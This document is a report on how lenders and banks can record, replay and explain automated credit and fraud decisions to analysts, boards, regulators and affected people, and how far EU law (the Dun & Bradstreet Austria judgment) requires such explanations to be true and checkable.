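# Explaining AI decisions to analysts, boards and regulators, and checking whether the explanations are true

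## What is being explained when an AI system makes a decision

Lenders, insurers, hospitals and courts use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to make decisions about people, or to recommend decisions that a person then makes. Such a system runs one or more statistical models on data about a case and returns a result. A person or another program then acts on the result, for example by granting a loan or blocking a card payment. Many of the models come from machine learning, which means that a program fitted them to past cases and nobody wrote them line by line, and many are too large for a person to read. Research that tries to give reasons for their results is called explainable AI. *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Broniatowski, 2021), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), traces interest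 in the problem back to the expert systems of the 1980s.

From here on, an *explanation* is an answer given to someone about why a particular decision came out as it did. The field has no settled vocabulary for such answers. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC conceded "a certain terminological inconsistency" in their technical specification on the subject (ISO/IEC, 2025). Some of the confusion is only about words, but some arises because people are explaining different things: a number that a model computed, the refusal that followed from it, or the way the model treats applicants in general.

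### The score, the decision and the explanation

A model produces an *output*. In credit scoring, this is usually a score, such as the estimated probability that the applicant will default (fail to repay). The *decision* is what the lender then does. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han, 2020) points out that refusing credit does not mean the lender has predicted a default. To get from the score to a decision, the lender usually estimates costs and benefits and then applies a threshold that someone chose.

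The same score can lead to different decisions, as a calculation with invented figures shows. Suppose a lender earns interest at rate r if the borrower repays and loses a share L of the loan if the borrower defaults. With a default probability of p, the expected profit per euro lent is (1 − p)·r − p·L, which is positive only when p is below r/(r + L). If L is 60%, the cut-off is 0.10/0.70, or about 14%, at 10% interest and 0.25/0.85, or about 29%, at 25% interest. An applicant with a score of 20% is therefore refused at the first rate and accepted at the second. (This ignores the likelihood that loans at higher rates default more often.) The applicant and the model are the same in both cases, so even a perfect account of how the model produced the 20% cannot explain why the decisions differ.

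An input can also change the score without changing the decision. In a chart from Fernández-Loría and colleagues, the size of the loan adds roughly 2.5 points to one person's estimated probability of default. Subtracting 2.5 points from the 20% above gives 17.5%, which is still over the 14% line, so the loan size made no difference to the refusal. This is a problem for anyone who gives an applicant an *attribution*, a list of numbers for how much each input contributed to an output, as the reason for the decision.

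Some decisions combine the outputs of several models. A retailer choosing whom to send a promotion might multiply one model's probability of a purchase by another model's estimate of its size, and the ranking by expected profit can then differ from the ranking by probability. Often a person also contributes to the decision. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) discusses COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. COMPAS leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, so judges have to take that into account themselves, and Rudin suspects that many do not know this. An explanation of a bail decision that covers only the score therefore leaves out how the judge used it. Sometimes the person disregards the output. In a field study of a radiology department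 cited by Fernández-Loría and colleagues, doctors often relied on their own diagnoses when the AI system's recommendation conflicted with them.

Some documents define "decision" differently. A March 2025 draft of the ISO/IEC specification (ISO/IEC, 2025) defined it as the item that the AI system produces to fulfil its task, so a bare score would count as a decision. A reader who finds the word in a technical file should check which definition the file uses.

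The same draft usefully distinguishes a *rationale* from a *justification*. A rationale names causes that affected the system's choice, while a justification names something sufficient for that choice, whether or not it affected the choice. Either counts as an explanation under the draft once someone has put it in a form that humans can understand. This definition is broad enough that a lender could explain a refusal by giving the applicant a sound reason that played no part in it.

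### One decision or the whole model

A *local* explanation covers a single case, such as why one applicant got a particular answer. A *global* explanation describes how the model behaves in general, for instance by listing the rules or inputs that determine its outputs. Developers, validators and regulators mostly need global explanations, and individual customers mostly need local ones, according to *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Financial Stability Institute, the arm of the Bank for International Settlements that supports financial supervisors.

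A global explanation of a model and an explanation of one decision can't substitute for each other. Suppose a lender truthfully reports that debt is the most influential factor across all its applicants. That is useful to a board, but it would mislead an applicant with no debt who was refused because her account was two months old. Likewise, a regulator who suspects a pattern of discrimination learns little from one well-explained refusal. Fernández-Loría and colleagues concede that a global explanation can be seen as explaining every decision the model might make. They add that the methods for producing one were not designed for individual decisions, and that a model can be explainable even if some decisions made with it are not. The calculation about interest rates shows one reason, which is that the model may be fully transparent while the threshold used to make the decision is kept in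 a separate spreadsheet.

### Models a person can read, and models that need explaining afterwards

Some models can be understood directly, without a separate explanation. A small *decision tree* is a branching set of if-then questions, and anyone can follow a case down the branches to its result. A short list of rules works the same way. Rudin calls such models interpretable and describes them as constrained in form, so that they are useful to someone or respect what people already know about the domain (for example, that risk never falls as some variable rises). There is no single test for interpretability, but size matters a good deal. Rudin and the Financial Stability Institute's paper both refer to a limit of about seven items that people can hold in mind at once, and ISO/IEC's draft says that a structure of millions of parameters is not usually intelligible even to someone with full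 access to it.

Rudin's best-known example compares COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors, with a model of three rules that use only age and the number of past crimes. CORELS, a machine-learning method that searches data for if-then patterns, produced the simpler model. Rudin reports that the two predict re-arrest equally well. Using more factors creates more chances for data-entry errors. If people mistype 1% of the survey entries, more than half of all surveys will contain at least one error, which can affect whether a person gets bail.

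When a model is too complicated to read, people usually rely on a *post-hoc explanation*, which a separate procedure produces after the model has given its output. The procedure often builds a second, simpler model that imitates the first. Where the stakes are high, Rudin advises building a readable model from the start instead.

Whether lenders can follow that advice depends on how much accuracy they would lose. Rudin calls the general trade-off between accuracy and readability a myth, arguing that simple and complicated methods tend to perform about equally on properly prepared tabular data with meaningful columns. On a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, writing seven years later, treat the trade-off as real and suggest that supervisors may have to accept less explainable models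 that perform better, given adequate safeguards. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because they focus on different models. Rudin's claim is strongest for tabular data, such as a conventional credit file. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues worry most about deep neural networks and large language models (the systems that generate text), which can have billions of parameters and which nobody proposes to replace with three rules. For an ordinary loan application, it seems fair to ask the lender to show what the unreadable model gains. Still, advice about what to build does not help a person whom an existing system has already refused, or a firm whose system links several models together.

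A model may be called a *black box* because it is too complicated for anyone to understand or because its owner keeps it secret. ISO/IEC's specification calls a model with no readable structure an "opaque box" and one that shows outsiders only its outputs a "closed box". A three-rule model behind a vendor's interface is closed but not opaque. Publishing its rules would let outsiders understand it, but publishing the parameters of a large neural network would not help most readers understand that model.

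### "Explainability" and "interpretability"

Nearly every policy document uses two words for these properties, and official bodies have assigned them in opposite ways. The Financial Stability Institute's paper defines *explainability* as the extent to which a human can get an account of why a model produced its output, such as why it recommended accepting an application. It defines *interpretability* as the extent to which a human can understand how the model works internally. On this usage, every inherently interpretable model is also explainable, but an explainable model may not be interpretable, because people can describe the behaviour of a model whose workings they cannot follow.

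NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of the framework that the US agency offers for managing AI risk, has it the other way round. There explainability answers "how" the system made a decision, and interpretability answers "why", together with what the decision means to the user. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues acknowledge the clash in a footnote. (NIST is revising the framework, so its wording may change.)

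Broniatowski, whose report argues for NIST's usage, gives the example of a rental applicant whom an algorithm recommends rejecting. In his terms, the *explanation* is that the statistical model's coefficients, applied to the applicant's data, give a probability of success below the decision threshold. The *interpretation* is that the applicant looks like a risk because they have little or no rental history, and that the remedy is to build one up. In his other example, a car's warning light, the explanation is an irregularity in the fuel flow and the interpretation is that the driver should go to a mechanic.

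So the swap is only approximate. NIST's interpretability requires that the answer mean something to the user in view of the system's purpose, while the Financial Stability Institute's explainability requires only a reason that a human can follow. Some financial authorities also define explainability differently from the Institute. Its paper quotes US agencies that in 2021 defined the term as "how an AI approach uses inputs to produce outputs", which is closer to mechanism than to reasons. A vendor who promises a bank an "explainable" model could mean that it will explain either the mechanism or the reasons, so the contract should specify which.

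From here on, this report uses the terms as the Financial Stability Institute does, but applies them to the whole decision, including thresholds, rules and human actions, and not just to the model's output. Both properties come in degrees. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note that a supervisor who asks whether a model is explainable may have to settle for "yes, to a certain extent".

### A small credit refusal

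The running example is an invented case small enough to work out by hand. A lender refuses applicants who have high debt, a short account history, or both, and grants the loan otherwise. Half the population has high debt and half has a short history. The two are independent, so each of the four combinations covers a quarter of the population.

| Debt | Account history | Share of population | Decision |
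|---|---|---|---|
| High | Short | 25% | Refuse |
| High | Long | 25% | Refuse |
| Low | Short | 25% | Refuse |
| Low | Long | 25% | Grant |

The applicant has high debt and a short history, so belongs in the first row. Either fact alone would have been enough for a refusal.

The lender also stores each applicant's postcode, but the rule does not use it. Everyone in this applicant's postcode happens to have high debt, so the lender refuses everyone who applies from there, compared with 75% of the whole population. Someone who saw only postcodes and outcomes would find that living there always goes with refusal.

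The example includes a postcode because real disputes have centred on variables like it. The news organisation ProPublica fitted its own simple model to COMPAS scores, found that this model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of racial bias. Rudin objects that one model can closely match another's results while using quite different inputs. Age and criminal history, on which most such scores depend, correlate with race in the data, and COMPAS may not depend on race beyond those correlations. Because COMPAS is proprietary, Rudin can show only that this is possible.

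Most of the complications described above do not arise in the credit refusal. The model has no score and no threshold to set, and the lender's decision is the same as the rule's output. The model is readable, and the table is a complete global explanation of it. However, the applicant has the refusal letter but not the table. An analyst reviewing the case, the lender's board and its regulator may each see more than the applicant does, and each wants to know something different. What should the lender tell each of them about why it refused this application, and how could any of them check whether the answer is true?

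## One decision record for analysts, boards, regulators and the person affected

The lender can answer all of them from one *decision record*, meaning everything it stored about this refusal: the inputs, the model version, the output, the rules it applied, any human actions and the timestamps. If each department reconstructs the case from its own files, the answers will probably diverge.

### What the record has to contain

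Firms usually log plenty, but in separate places. The software that runs the model keeps one log, the software that applies business rules keeps another, and staff note their own actions in a case file. Solozobov (2026), in *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems*, looked at more than 25 existing formats for recording automated decisions and found none that joined these parts into one record. (Solozobov was proposing a new format to fill that gap, and so had some interest in finding it.)

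For the credit refusal, the main fields would look like this, with invented dates:

| Part of the record | Entry | Why someone may need it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs as the rule received them | Debt: high. Account history: short | The applicant's debt may have changed since |
| Source and date of each input | Debt: credit bureau, 1 March. History: lender's own system, 3 March | To find out who supplied a wrong value |
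| Data held but not used | Postcode | To answer a claim that the postcode decided the case |
| Version of the model or rules | Rule version 4 | The lender may have changed the rule since |
| Score and threshold | None | With a scoring model, the same score can lead to different decisions |
| Output and final decision | Refuse, refuse | The two differ if a person overrode the system |
| Human action | None | To know who is answerable for the outcome |
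| Times | Application 10:41, decision 10:42, 3 March | To match the decision to the versions then in use |

A real lender would work out "high" from an amount in euros, so its record would also need the amount and the cut-off. If an employee had overridden the rule, Solozobov's format would require the original output, the new one, the time, the person and their reason. It also has a field for how long the person took, which is useful because an approval two seconds after the output suggests nobody opened the file.

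Copying every input into the record creates a privacy risk, so some designs instead store a *hash*, a short code computed from the data that changes if the data changes. *ClinGuard* (2026), a framework for AI agents that coordinate clinical care, combines a hash with pointers to the patient's files, and Solozobov recommends hashing personal data by default. Khatchadourian (2026) points out in *Replayable Financial Agents* that a hash can show that a value changed, but explaining the change requires the value itself. A lender that kept only a hash of an applicant's debt could confirm a figure the applicant supplied, but could not tell them what figure it had used. A plain hash also would not protect the applicant's privacy if the only possible values were "high" and "low", because anyone could hash both and see which one matched.

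If a language model took part in the decision, the record also needs the full prompt (including the lender's standing instructions), the documents the system retrieved, every call to an outside tool, and the sampling settings, which control how randomly the model picks its words. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) distinguishes a tool's response, which is an observation, from the model's statement of what the response means, which is an interpretation. If a credit bureau's server returns an error and the model writes "no debts found", the record should contain both.

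Such a record can easily contain small errors. Khatchadourian's logs listed a *temperature* of zero (the least random setting) for requests that had not specified one. When the software could not find a decision in a model's answer, it filled in a default such as "investigate", and the logs did not distinguish these defaults from the model's own decisions. A lender with the same bug might defend a refusal that no model produced. The lender should therefore store the model's raw answer and the settings actually sent.

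How the lender arranges the files also matters. *Reliable Before Profitable* (2026), a paper on AI agents that develop trading strategies, describes a test in which a language model audited 44 run records. When the files were linked and sorted by stage, the auditor found all the required evidence, and replay reproduced all 44 decisions. When the same files were unsorted, the auditor found 43.2% of the evidence, and replay reproduced none of the decisions. The auditor had a fixed number of lookups, so a person who could keep searching might have done better with the unsorted files, but a regulator with thousands of cases also has limited time for each one.

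The logs that developers keep are a poor substitute for a decision record. In *Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications*, Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues (2025) studied 85 open-source projects whose developers showed some concern for privacy, fairness, explainability or safety. Of the 340 log statements they sampled, 73% contained no metric and were mostly for debugging. More than half the projects used software to explain models, but the developers did not log the resulting attributions. Banks may well keep better records for their production systems. But if a developer views an explanation on a screen and nobody saves it, neither the analyst nor the regulator can use it later.

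According to Solozobov, even a perfect record of a neural network's decision doesn't show how the model got from inputs to output. It contains the inputs, the output, the version and the confidence score. The record can contain the whole path from inputs to decision when the system uses readable rules, as in the credit refusal.

### Replaying a decision

*Replaying* a decision means running it again on the recorded inputs, with everything else unchanged, and comparing the result with the record. For the credit refusal, someone enters high debt and a short history into version 4 of the rule, which should produce a refusal again. Any other result means either the record is wrong or the lender has not kept version 4 intact. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* distinguishes replay from asking a model afterwards for its reasons, which only generates new text.

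Replay fails when something it needs is missing, for example because a vendor has withdrawn the model. It can also mislead when the data have changed. Suppose the applicant pays off the debt and waits until the account is old enough. Running the rule on today's data would then grant the loan, but that wouldn't show that the March refusal was a mistake. Khatchadourian therefore separates live reruns from replays against frozen data, and asks anyone who reports a replay to specify what they held fixed.

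Language models pose a harder problem because they normally pick each word partly at random. Setting the temperature to zero should remove this randomness by making the model take the most likely word every time, but the output often still varies. In *LLM Output Drift*, Khatchadourian and Franco (2025) ran five models on financial tasks, 16 times per condition. At temperature zero, two models with 7–8 billion parameters produced identical text every time, while a model with 120 billion parameters had a consistency of only 12.5% (confidence interval 3.5–36%). Khatchadourian and Franco conclude that larger models are less suitable for regulated work. I would give that conclusion little weight because they tested only one model of that size, they counted any difference in wording as a failure, and both work for IBM, which makes one of the two consistent models.

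They also cite a test by the company Thinking Machines Lab, in which a still larger model gave 80 different answers to 1,000 identical requests at temperature zero. Willison (2025), a software blogger, quotes the lab's explanation that the server processes requests in batches, whose size depends on how busy it is. Batch size slightly affects the arithmetic, and when two words are almost equally likely, a tiny numerical difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the text may then differ too. An exact replay would need the same batch conditions, which a lender using someone else's server can't normally see or reproduce. Whoever runs the server can fix this with code the lab has published, which makes the arithmetic independent of batch size.

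A system can also reach the same decision by different steps. Khatchadourian's *DFAH-Bench* (2026) had two commercial models each handle 100 invented compliance and data-quality cases three times. On average, 94–95% of the runs gave the most common decision for their case, but only 45–52% followed the most common sequence of tool calls, with the same inputs and results. (With three runs per case, that figure can't fall below 33%.) Some of the variation was only in the wording of a free-text field, but some changed the evidence the model retrieved. In one case, the model searched for earlier fixes with slightly different terms and found nothing in one run but a history of 50 similar cases in the other two, yet it escalated the case every time.

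Agreement between runs also does not prove that the records are complete. Khatchadourian deleted the same tool calls from the records of 48 runs, and the records still agreed perfectly. Comparing them with a separate log, kept by the software that dispatched the calls, exposed the deletions in all 48. A lender that wants to rely on its records should keep a second log of this kind.

One matching replay is also weak evidence that a system is consistent. Khatchadourian calculates that a system that gives a different answer one time in ten will still give the same answer in all of three independent runs 73% of the time, and in all of eight runs about 43% of the time.

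### Detecting later changes to the record

Replay is little use if the lender can edit the record beforehand without anyone noticing. A *hash chain* makes such edits detectable. Each record includes the hash of the record before it. Suppose someone at the lender changes "version 4" to "version 5" in the record of the March refusal. The hash of that record changes and no longer matches the copy in the next one. To hide the edit, they would have to recompute the hash of every later record. They can do that if they control the whole log, so someone outside the lender, such as an auditor, should regularly receive the latest hash.

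Checking a long chain would mean handing over a lot of records about other customers. Kareem and Çeliktaş (2026), in *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems*, avoid this for credit decisions with a *Merkle tree*, in which the lender hashes the records in groups, then hashes those hashes in groups, and so on until one hash remains at the top. To prove that a refusal belongs to the tree, the lender shows that record and the neighbouring hashes on the way up. With 10,000 records in groups of 32, there are three levels and at most 31 neighbours at each, so 93 hashes are enough. (The paper puts the number at three, which seems to be the number of levels.)

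Kareem and Çeliktaş assume that whoever issues the records is honest. If the lender writes a false record at 10:42, the chain will preserve it. Hashes can show that nobody changed a record afterwards, but not that it was true when it was written.

If the credit bureau later admits that the debt figure was wrong, the lender should make the correction in a new record that refers to the old one, and leave the old one unchanged. *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (2026) suggests enforcing this with database permissions that let staff insert entries but not update or delete them. A ban on deletion can conflict with a customer's right to have personal data erased. The lender could encrypt the personal data, store it outside the chain and destroy the key on request, but it could then no longer replay the decision.

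### The analyst

The analyst who reviews the case wants to know whether this decision is right and what to check. The sources and dates matter most, because a wrong input is the error that an analyst can most easily find. For the credit refusal, the lender could write:

> This application was refused under the rule because debt is high and the account history is short. Either reason would have been enough. You can check the debt with the credit bureau (figure of 1 March) and the account's opening date in our system. If only one of them is wrong, the refusal still follows from the rule. The rule does not use anything else in the file, including the postcode.

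As with bail scores, the last sentence matters because an analyst who knows what the rule ignores can decide whether something else in the file justifies an override.

*Explainability Solution Space* (Mestre, Albert and colleagues, 2026) describes two groups of staff who handle cases at a bank that blocks suspicious card payments. Fraud analysts need the details behind an alert to decide whether to override it, while customer service agents need a short, non-technical explanation for the cardholder. The paper's framework gives both groups a single score for how useful an explanation is, and the paper acknowledges that this hides their different needs. I think agents should have the text that the customer receives, with a link to the analyst's version. Whether explanations of any kind help analysts make better decisions is a separate, empirical question.

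### The board

A board can't review individual refusals, so it needs to know how often the system is wrong, whom its errors harm, and what the firm doesn't know. The credit example has no error rates, but Mestre and colleagues give enough figures to calculate some for their fraud system. That system handles 4.2 million payments a day, of which 0.08% are fraudulent. It flags 83% of the fraudulent payments (its *recall*), and 71% of the payments it flags are fraudulent (its *precision*).

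So there are 4,200,000 × 0.0008 = 3,360 fraudulent payments a day, and the system catches 3,360 × 0.83, or about 2,790. These make up 71% of all flags, so the system raises 2,790 / 0.71, or about 3,930 flags a day.

| Payments per day (rounded) | Fraudulent | Legitimate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 2,790 | 1,140 | 3,930 |
| Not flagged | 570 | 4,195,500 | 4,196,070 |
| Total | 3,360 | 4,196,640 | 4,200,000 |

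About 1,140 flags a day are wrong, or roughly 416,000 a year. The number of customers wrongly flagged is much more informative for the board than the system's accuracy. The system is correct on 99.96% of payments, but a system that never flagged anything would be correct on 99.92%.

The bank in this example is fictional. The paper's abstract describes the system as deployed, but according to the limitations section, the figures come from a "representative system profile" rather than a particular bank. They are good enough to practise on, but they aren't evidence of how often real banks make mistakes. The system blocks some flagged payments and sends others to an analyst, but the paper doesn't give the proportions.

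A real board should ask for that split and ask who the 1,140 people are. The model's inputs include the distance from the cardholder's home region, so it may wrongly flag frequent travellers far more often than other cardholders. The board should also ask which data the 71% came from, because precision depends on how common fraud is. If fraud halved and the same model kept flagging legitimate payments at the same rate, precision would fall to about 55%. A test set with a higher proportion of fraud than real traffic would therefore overstate precision.

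For credit, the hardest thing to know is how many refusals were mistakes. A bank can ask a cardholder whether a payment was genuine, but a lender never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid. The board's version of the credit refusal should admit this:

> Our rule refuses 75% of applicants: 25% for high debt alone, 25% for a short account history alone and 25% for both. We refused the application of 3 March for both reasons. We refuse every applicant from that applicant's postcode because they all have high debt. We do not know how many of the people we refuse would have repaid.

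The lender could find out by granting loans to a small random sample of people whom the rule would refuse. That costs money, and only the board can decide whether the answer is worth it. According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, international standards on models for regulatory capital make the board and senior management ultimately responsible for understanding the limits of a model's output, so not having been told about them is a weak defence. The board also decides whether to fund proper records. One developer in Foalem and colleagues' survey said that logging at their organisation did nothing for responsible AI because its leadership lacked commitment.

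### The regulator

A regulator wants proof, and for all cases, not just the one that somebody complained about. For the credit rule, the lender can provide it:

> Version 4 of our rule refuses anyone with high debt or a short account history and grants everyone else a loan. We attach the rule, a test of all four combinations of inputs, and the record of every decision we made with version 4. The applicant of 3 March had high debt and a short history. The rule does not use postcode, but we refuse 100% of applicants from this applicant's postcode, compared with 75% overall.

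Testing every possible input works here because there are only four. The fraud model has 87 input variables, and even with only two values each, they would have 2^87 combinations, or about 10^26. The regulator therefore has to rely on a sample, and should pick the cases itself. If 300 randomly chosen records all replay correctly, it can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all records would fail. For a bank with 4.2 million payments a day, 1% is still 42,000 payments a day.

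This works only if the bank kept enough information about every decision. To save space and time, Solozobov proposes three levels of record, the lightest of which contains the outcome, the time and a hash but no inputs. A lender with only this record could prove that it refused someone but couldn't explain why. Solozobov would keep full records only for high-stakes or unusual decisions, but I don't think the saving is worth it for the fraud system. Solozobov estimates that a full record takes 5–20 kilobytes, so records of all 4.2 million payments would take up 21–84 gigabytes a day, which a bank can afford. Keeping full records only of flagged payments would cut that to less than 80 megabytes, but nobody could investigate the 570 frauds that the system missed each day.

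### The person affected

The applicant needs to know which facts the lender used and where it got them, so that they can contest the decision. They also need to know what would have been enough for approval, so that they can change the outcome next time.

> We refused your application of 3 March because your debt was high and your account history was short. Either reason alone was enough for us to refuse, so you would have needed both lower debt and a longer account history. We took your debt figure from the credit bureau on 1 March and your account history from our own records. If you tell us you think either is wrong, a member of staff will check it. We did not use your postcode. Our rules may change before you apply again.

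Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that ordinary customers may be better served by a statement of what would have changed the outcome, such as a debt 15% lower, than by a technical account. That suits cases where a single change is enough. Here such a statement could easily be wrong. Lower debt alone would not have got the applicant the loan, and an applicant who was told otherwise might spend a year's savings on paying off a debt and be refused again. The warning about future rules is included because a statement that was true in March may not hold next year.

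Many people never receive an explanation. Mestre and colleagues propose generating this kind of statement only for blocked payments that are disputed or sent to an analyst, which they estimate at 2–5% of blocks. Even if all 3,930 daily flags were blocks, that would be fewer than 200 explanations a day, so at least 940 of the 1,140 wrongly flagged cardholders would get none. The paper allows for explaining every block, though this could slow payments at busy times.

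### Keeping the four versions consistent

The four versions of the credit refusal differ a lot. The applicant's version leaves out the refusal rate in their postcode, and the board's leaves out the credit bureau. Versions may omit things as long as they don't contradict each other. A simple test is to put all the statements in one document and check whether they could all be true of the same record.

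The rule has to cover what readers will reasonably conclude, as well as the literal words. "We refused you because of your high debt" is true and contradicts nothing in the analyst's version, but most applicants would conclude from it that lower debt would have been enough, which does contradict that version. An omission that leads the reader to a false conclusion should count as a contradiction.

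A bank can give people conflicting explanations of the same decision without anyone lying. For a payment fraud system, Mestre and colleagues recommend attributions for every payment, statements of what would have changed the outcome for disputed payments, and a weekly set of if-then rules that approximates the model for auditors and regulators. They found that no single method suited everyone, but they based this on their own ratings and leave user studies to future work. Each method is a separate computation with its own errors, so the cardholder might hear that the payment was too large while the regulator reads a rule that doesn't include the amount. A bank that uses several methods should compare their results for the same payment before sending them out. If the results disagree, either at least one is wrong or the methods are measuring different things.

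Corrections can also cause contradictions. If the bureau corrects the debt figure, the lender has to update every version that relied on it. This is much easier if each version carries the same reference number as the decision record.

### Gaming, trade secrets and length

Firms have some good reasons to tell people less. In an example from Mestre and colleagues, a bank might tell a cardholder that a payment would have gone through if the amount had been below £120 and the merchant's country had matched the cardholder's registered location. This helps an honest customer, but a thief with a stolen card could also use it to avoid being blocked, by keeping payments below £120 and choosing merchants in the cardholder's country. They also note that fraudsters adapt to detection. A bank could first confirm that it is talking to the cardholder, and then say that the payment was unusual for the account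 without giving the limits.

The argument is much weaker for credit. If an applicant learns that high debt leads to refusals and pays off the debt, they are doing what the lender wants. An applicant could hide a debt for a week around the application, but the remedy for that is better data.

Vendors and lenders also invoke trade secrets. The applicant doesn't need the formula to contest a wrong debt figure, and the regulator can inspect the formula in confidence. Secrecy can therefore justify a shorter letter to the applicant, but not an incomplete record. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends that records distinguish evidence that someone withheld from evidence that the system never captured. The answers people receive should include the same distinction, because they can appeal to someone with the power to inspect withheld evidence, but there may be nothing to inspect if the system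 never captured it.

Length is an easier problem, because all the versions come from the same record. A regulator needs more detail than an applicant will read, so the lender can put the short version first and give more detail to readers who ask for it and are entitled to it.

### When a vendor holds the evidence

The lender often holds only part of this record. Piernot and Ana Jankov explain in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, an article for the privacy association IAPP, that the organisation that has to explain a decision often lacks the evidence because different companies supply the model, the data, the software and the hosting. Firms that connect to an outside AI service often log what they send and receive, but not the model version, the retrieved documents, the thresholds or any later processing. Piernot and Jankov both work for private firms in this field, but Pérez-Cruz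 and colleagues report a similar problem. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, half the respondents said they only partly understood the AI they used, because other companies had supplied the models. Vendors may also refuse to explain how their models work.

Supervisors disagree about what firms should do when they can't fully understand a vendor's model. According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, US guidance lets banks rely more on testing how the model responds to different inputs and on comparing it with other models. Japan's guidance accepts validation based on the best available information. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates is stricter and says firms must not consider a third-party model fit for purpose if they don't fully understand it. Applied literally, this would probably rule out most commercial language models. The more lenient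 approaches allow a bank to refuse someone for reasons it can't reconstruct.

Before it faces that choice, a lender can store the exact request and response for every decision, along with its own thresholds and rules. It can also send the vendor the same set of test applications every week to detect unannounced changes to the model. It needs the vendor for the rest of the record, so the contract should require the vendor to state the model version with each response, give notice of changes, and provide access to old versions for as long as customers can challenge decisions. After a customer complains, the lender has much less bargaining power, and the vendor may already have deleted the model.

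## What the law asks of an explanation

A lender is legally required to give only some of the explanations in the previous section. Which ones depends on where it lends, what kind of system it used and whether a person took part in the decision. The rules also differ on how much an explanation must contain and whether anyone outside the lender can check that it is true.

### A ten-euro phone contract

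The European Union's highest court, the Court of Justice, dealt with most of these points in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a dispute about a mobile phone contract. A phone operator turned down a customer, whom the judgment calls CK, because an automated assessment by the credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her unable to afford €10 a month.

CK relied on Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. It entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions about them that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. CK asked the bureau for the explanation, although it was the operator that had refused the contract. The Court of Justice allows such a request in some cases. In a 2023 judgment about the German bureau SCHUFA, it held that computing a score can itself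 be an automated decision if another firm draws strongly on the score. EU law may therefore treat what a bank would call a model's output as a decision.

The Austrian data protection authority ordered the bureau to explain how it had scored CK. The bureau challenged the order in court, claiming that anything beyond what it had already told her was protected as a trade secret. It had given her a score and said that certain socio-demographic data had received "equal weighting". In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court decided that this did not let her understand how the bureau had arrived at the score. That judgment became final, but the bureau supplied nothing further. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the judgment, found that the bureau had done enough, and CK sued the city.

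The Vienna court now had to say exactly what the bureau must hand over, and appointed an expert to help. The expert's minimum list was:

- the personal data about CK that went into the score, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula
- the value the bureau had given CK for each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value (all ages from 30 to 39, say)

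The expert also wanted a list of scores that the bureau had calculated by the same rule in the six months before CK's score and the six months after, so that CK could check these items.

The extra scores matter because the first four items would only let CK recompute her own score. A bureau could invent a formula and a set of values that produce any score it likes, and her calculation would still come out right. Suppose a bureau rates address, age and sex from 0 to 100 and claims to average them. A customer rated 90, 60 and 90 should then score 80, and so should a customer rated 60, 90 and 90, because the order doesn't affect the average. If the list shows 40 for the second customer, the bureau did not use the formula it disclosed. But this test requires other people's data, so the Vienna court asked whether an authority or a court could look at the data on CK's behalf.

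The information the bureau gave CK, including the score, showed very good credit standing, but the actual profiling had led to her being treated as a bad risk for payments of ten euros a month. The Vienna court therefore wanted a way to test such information. It argued that if she had no right to verify what she was told, any company could supply false information and the right of access would be useless.

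### What the Court of Justice decided

The Court ruled on 27 February 2025, more than five years after the Austrian judgment that CK was trying to enforce. It held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people a genuine right to an explanation of both how the automated mechanism works and the result it produced for them. Lawyers had long disputed this because the GDPR mentions "an explanation" only in its recitals, the introductory part that guides interpretation but is not binding by itself.

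The explanation has to describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, in a way that lets them understand which of their data the system used. The company must do this even if the system is complex. Giving only a complicated formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. For profiling like CK's, the Court suggested that the Vienna court might accept a statement of how far different personal data would have led to a different result, which is a counterfactual explanation.

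The Court did not adopt the expert's list. It objected only to a formula given alone, so it did not forbid a national court to order disclosure of a formula together with a plain explanation. For the credit refusal, the letter to the applicant in the previous section would probably be enough, because it names the two facts the lender used and explains that both would have had to be different.

CK got only part of what she wanted on verification. She may check that the personal data about her are correct, under a different part of Article 15. She may also demand the profile that the bureau actually sent to the operator, if the bureau withheld it. If the actual profiling produced a different result from the "equal weighting" that the bureau described to her, the bureau must explain how it obtained that result. But the Court did not give her the neighbouring scores, or any general right to enough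 information to test the explanation.

A false explanation is therefore unlawful, because it does not describe the procedure actually used, but the person who receives it may have no way to find out that it is false. CK noticed only because the bureau's account contradicted the outcome. If the bureau had sent her a low score with an invented reason, she would have seen no grounds to complain.

A company may not refuse outright to explain a decision because of trade secrets. If it believes the explanation would reveal a secret or another person's data, it must give the protected information to the supervisory authority or the court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the applicant receives. The Court rejected an Austrian provision that excluded access as a rule whenever access would compromise a business secret, because national law may not decide the outcome of that weighing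 in advance.

This procedure is the best reply to the objection that nobody can check the explanation, but it is only partly convincing. An authority that holds the formula can run it on CK's data and see whether the result matches, and the GDPR empowers authorities to obtain all the information they need for their work. However, the Vienna court asked whether an authority should use protected material to verify that the explanation is true, and the Court's answer deals only with how much to disclose. The duty to hand over the material also arises only when the company claims protection. If a company sends a short, false and confident explanation and claims no secret, somebody would have to persuade the authority to investigate.

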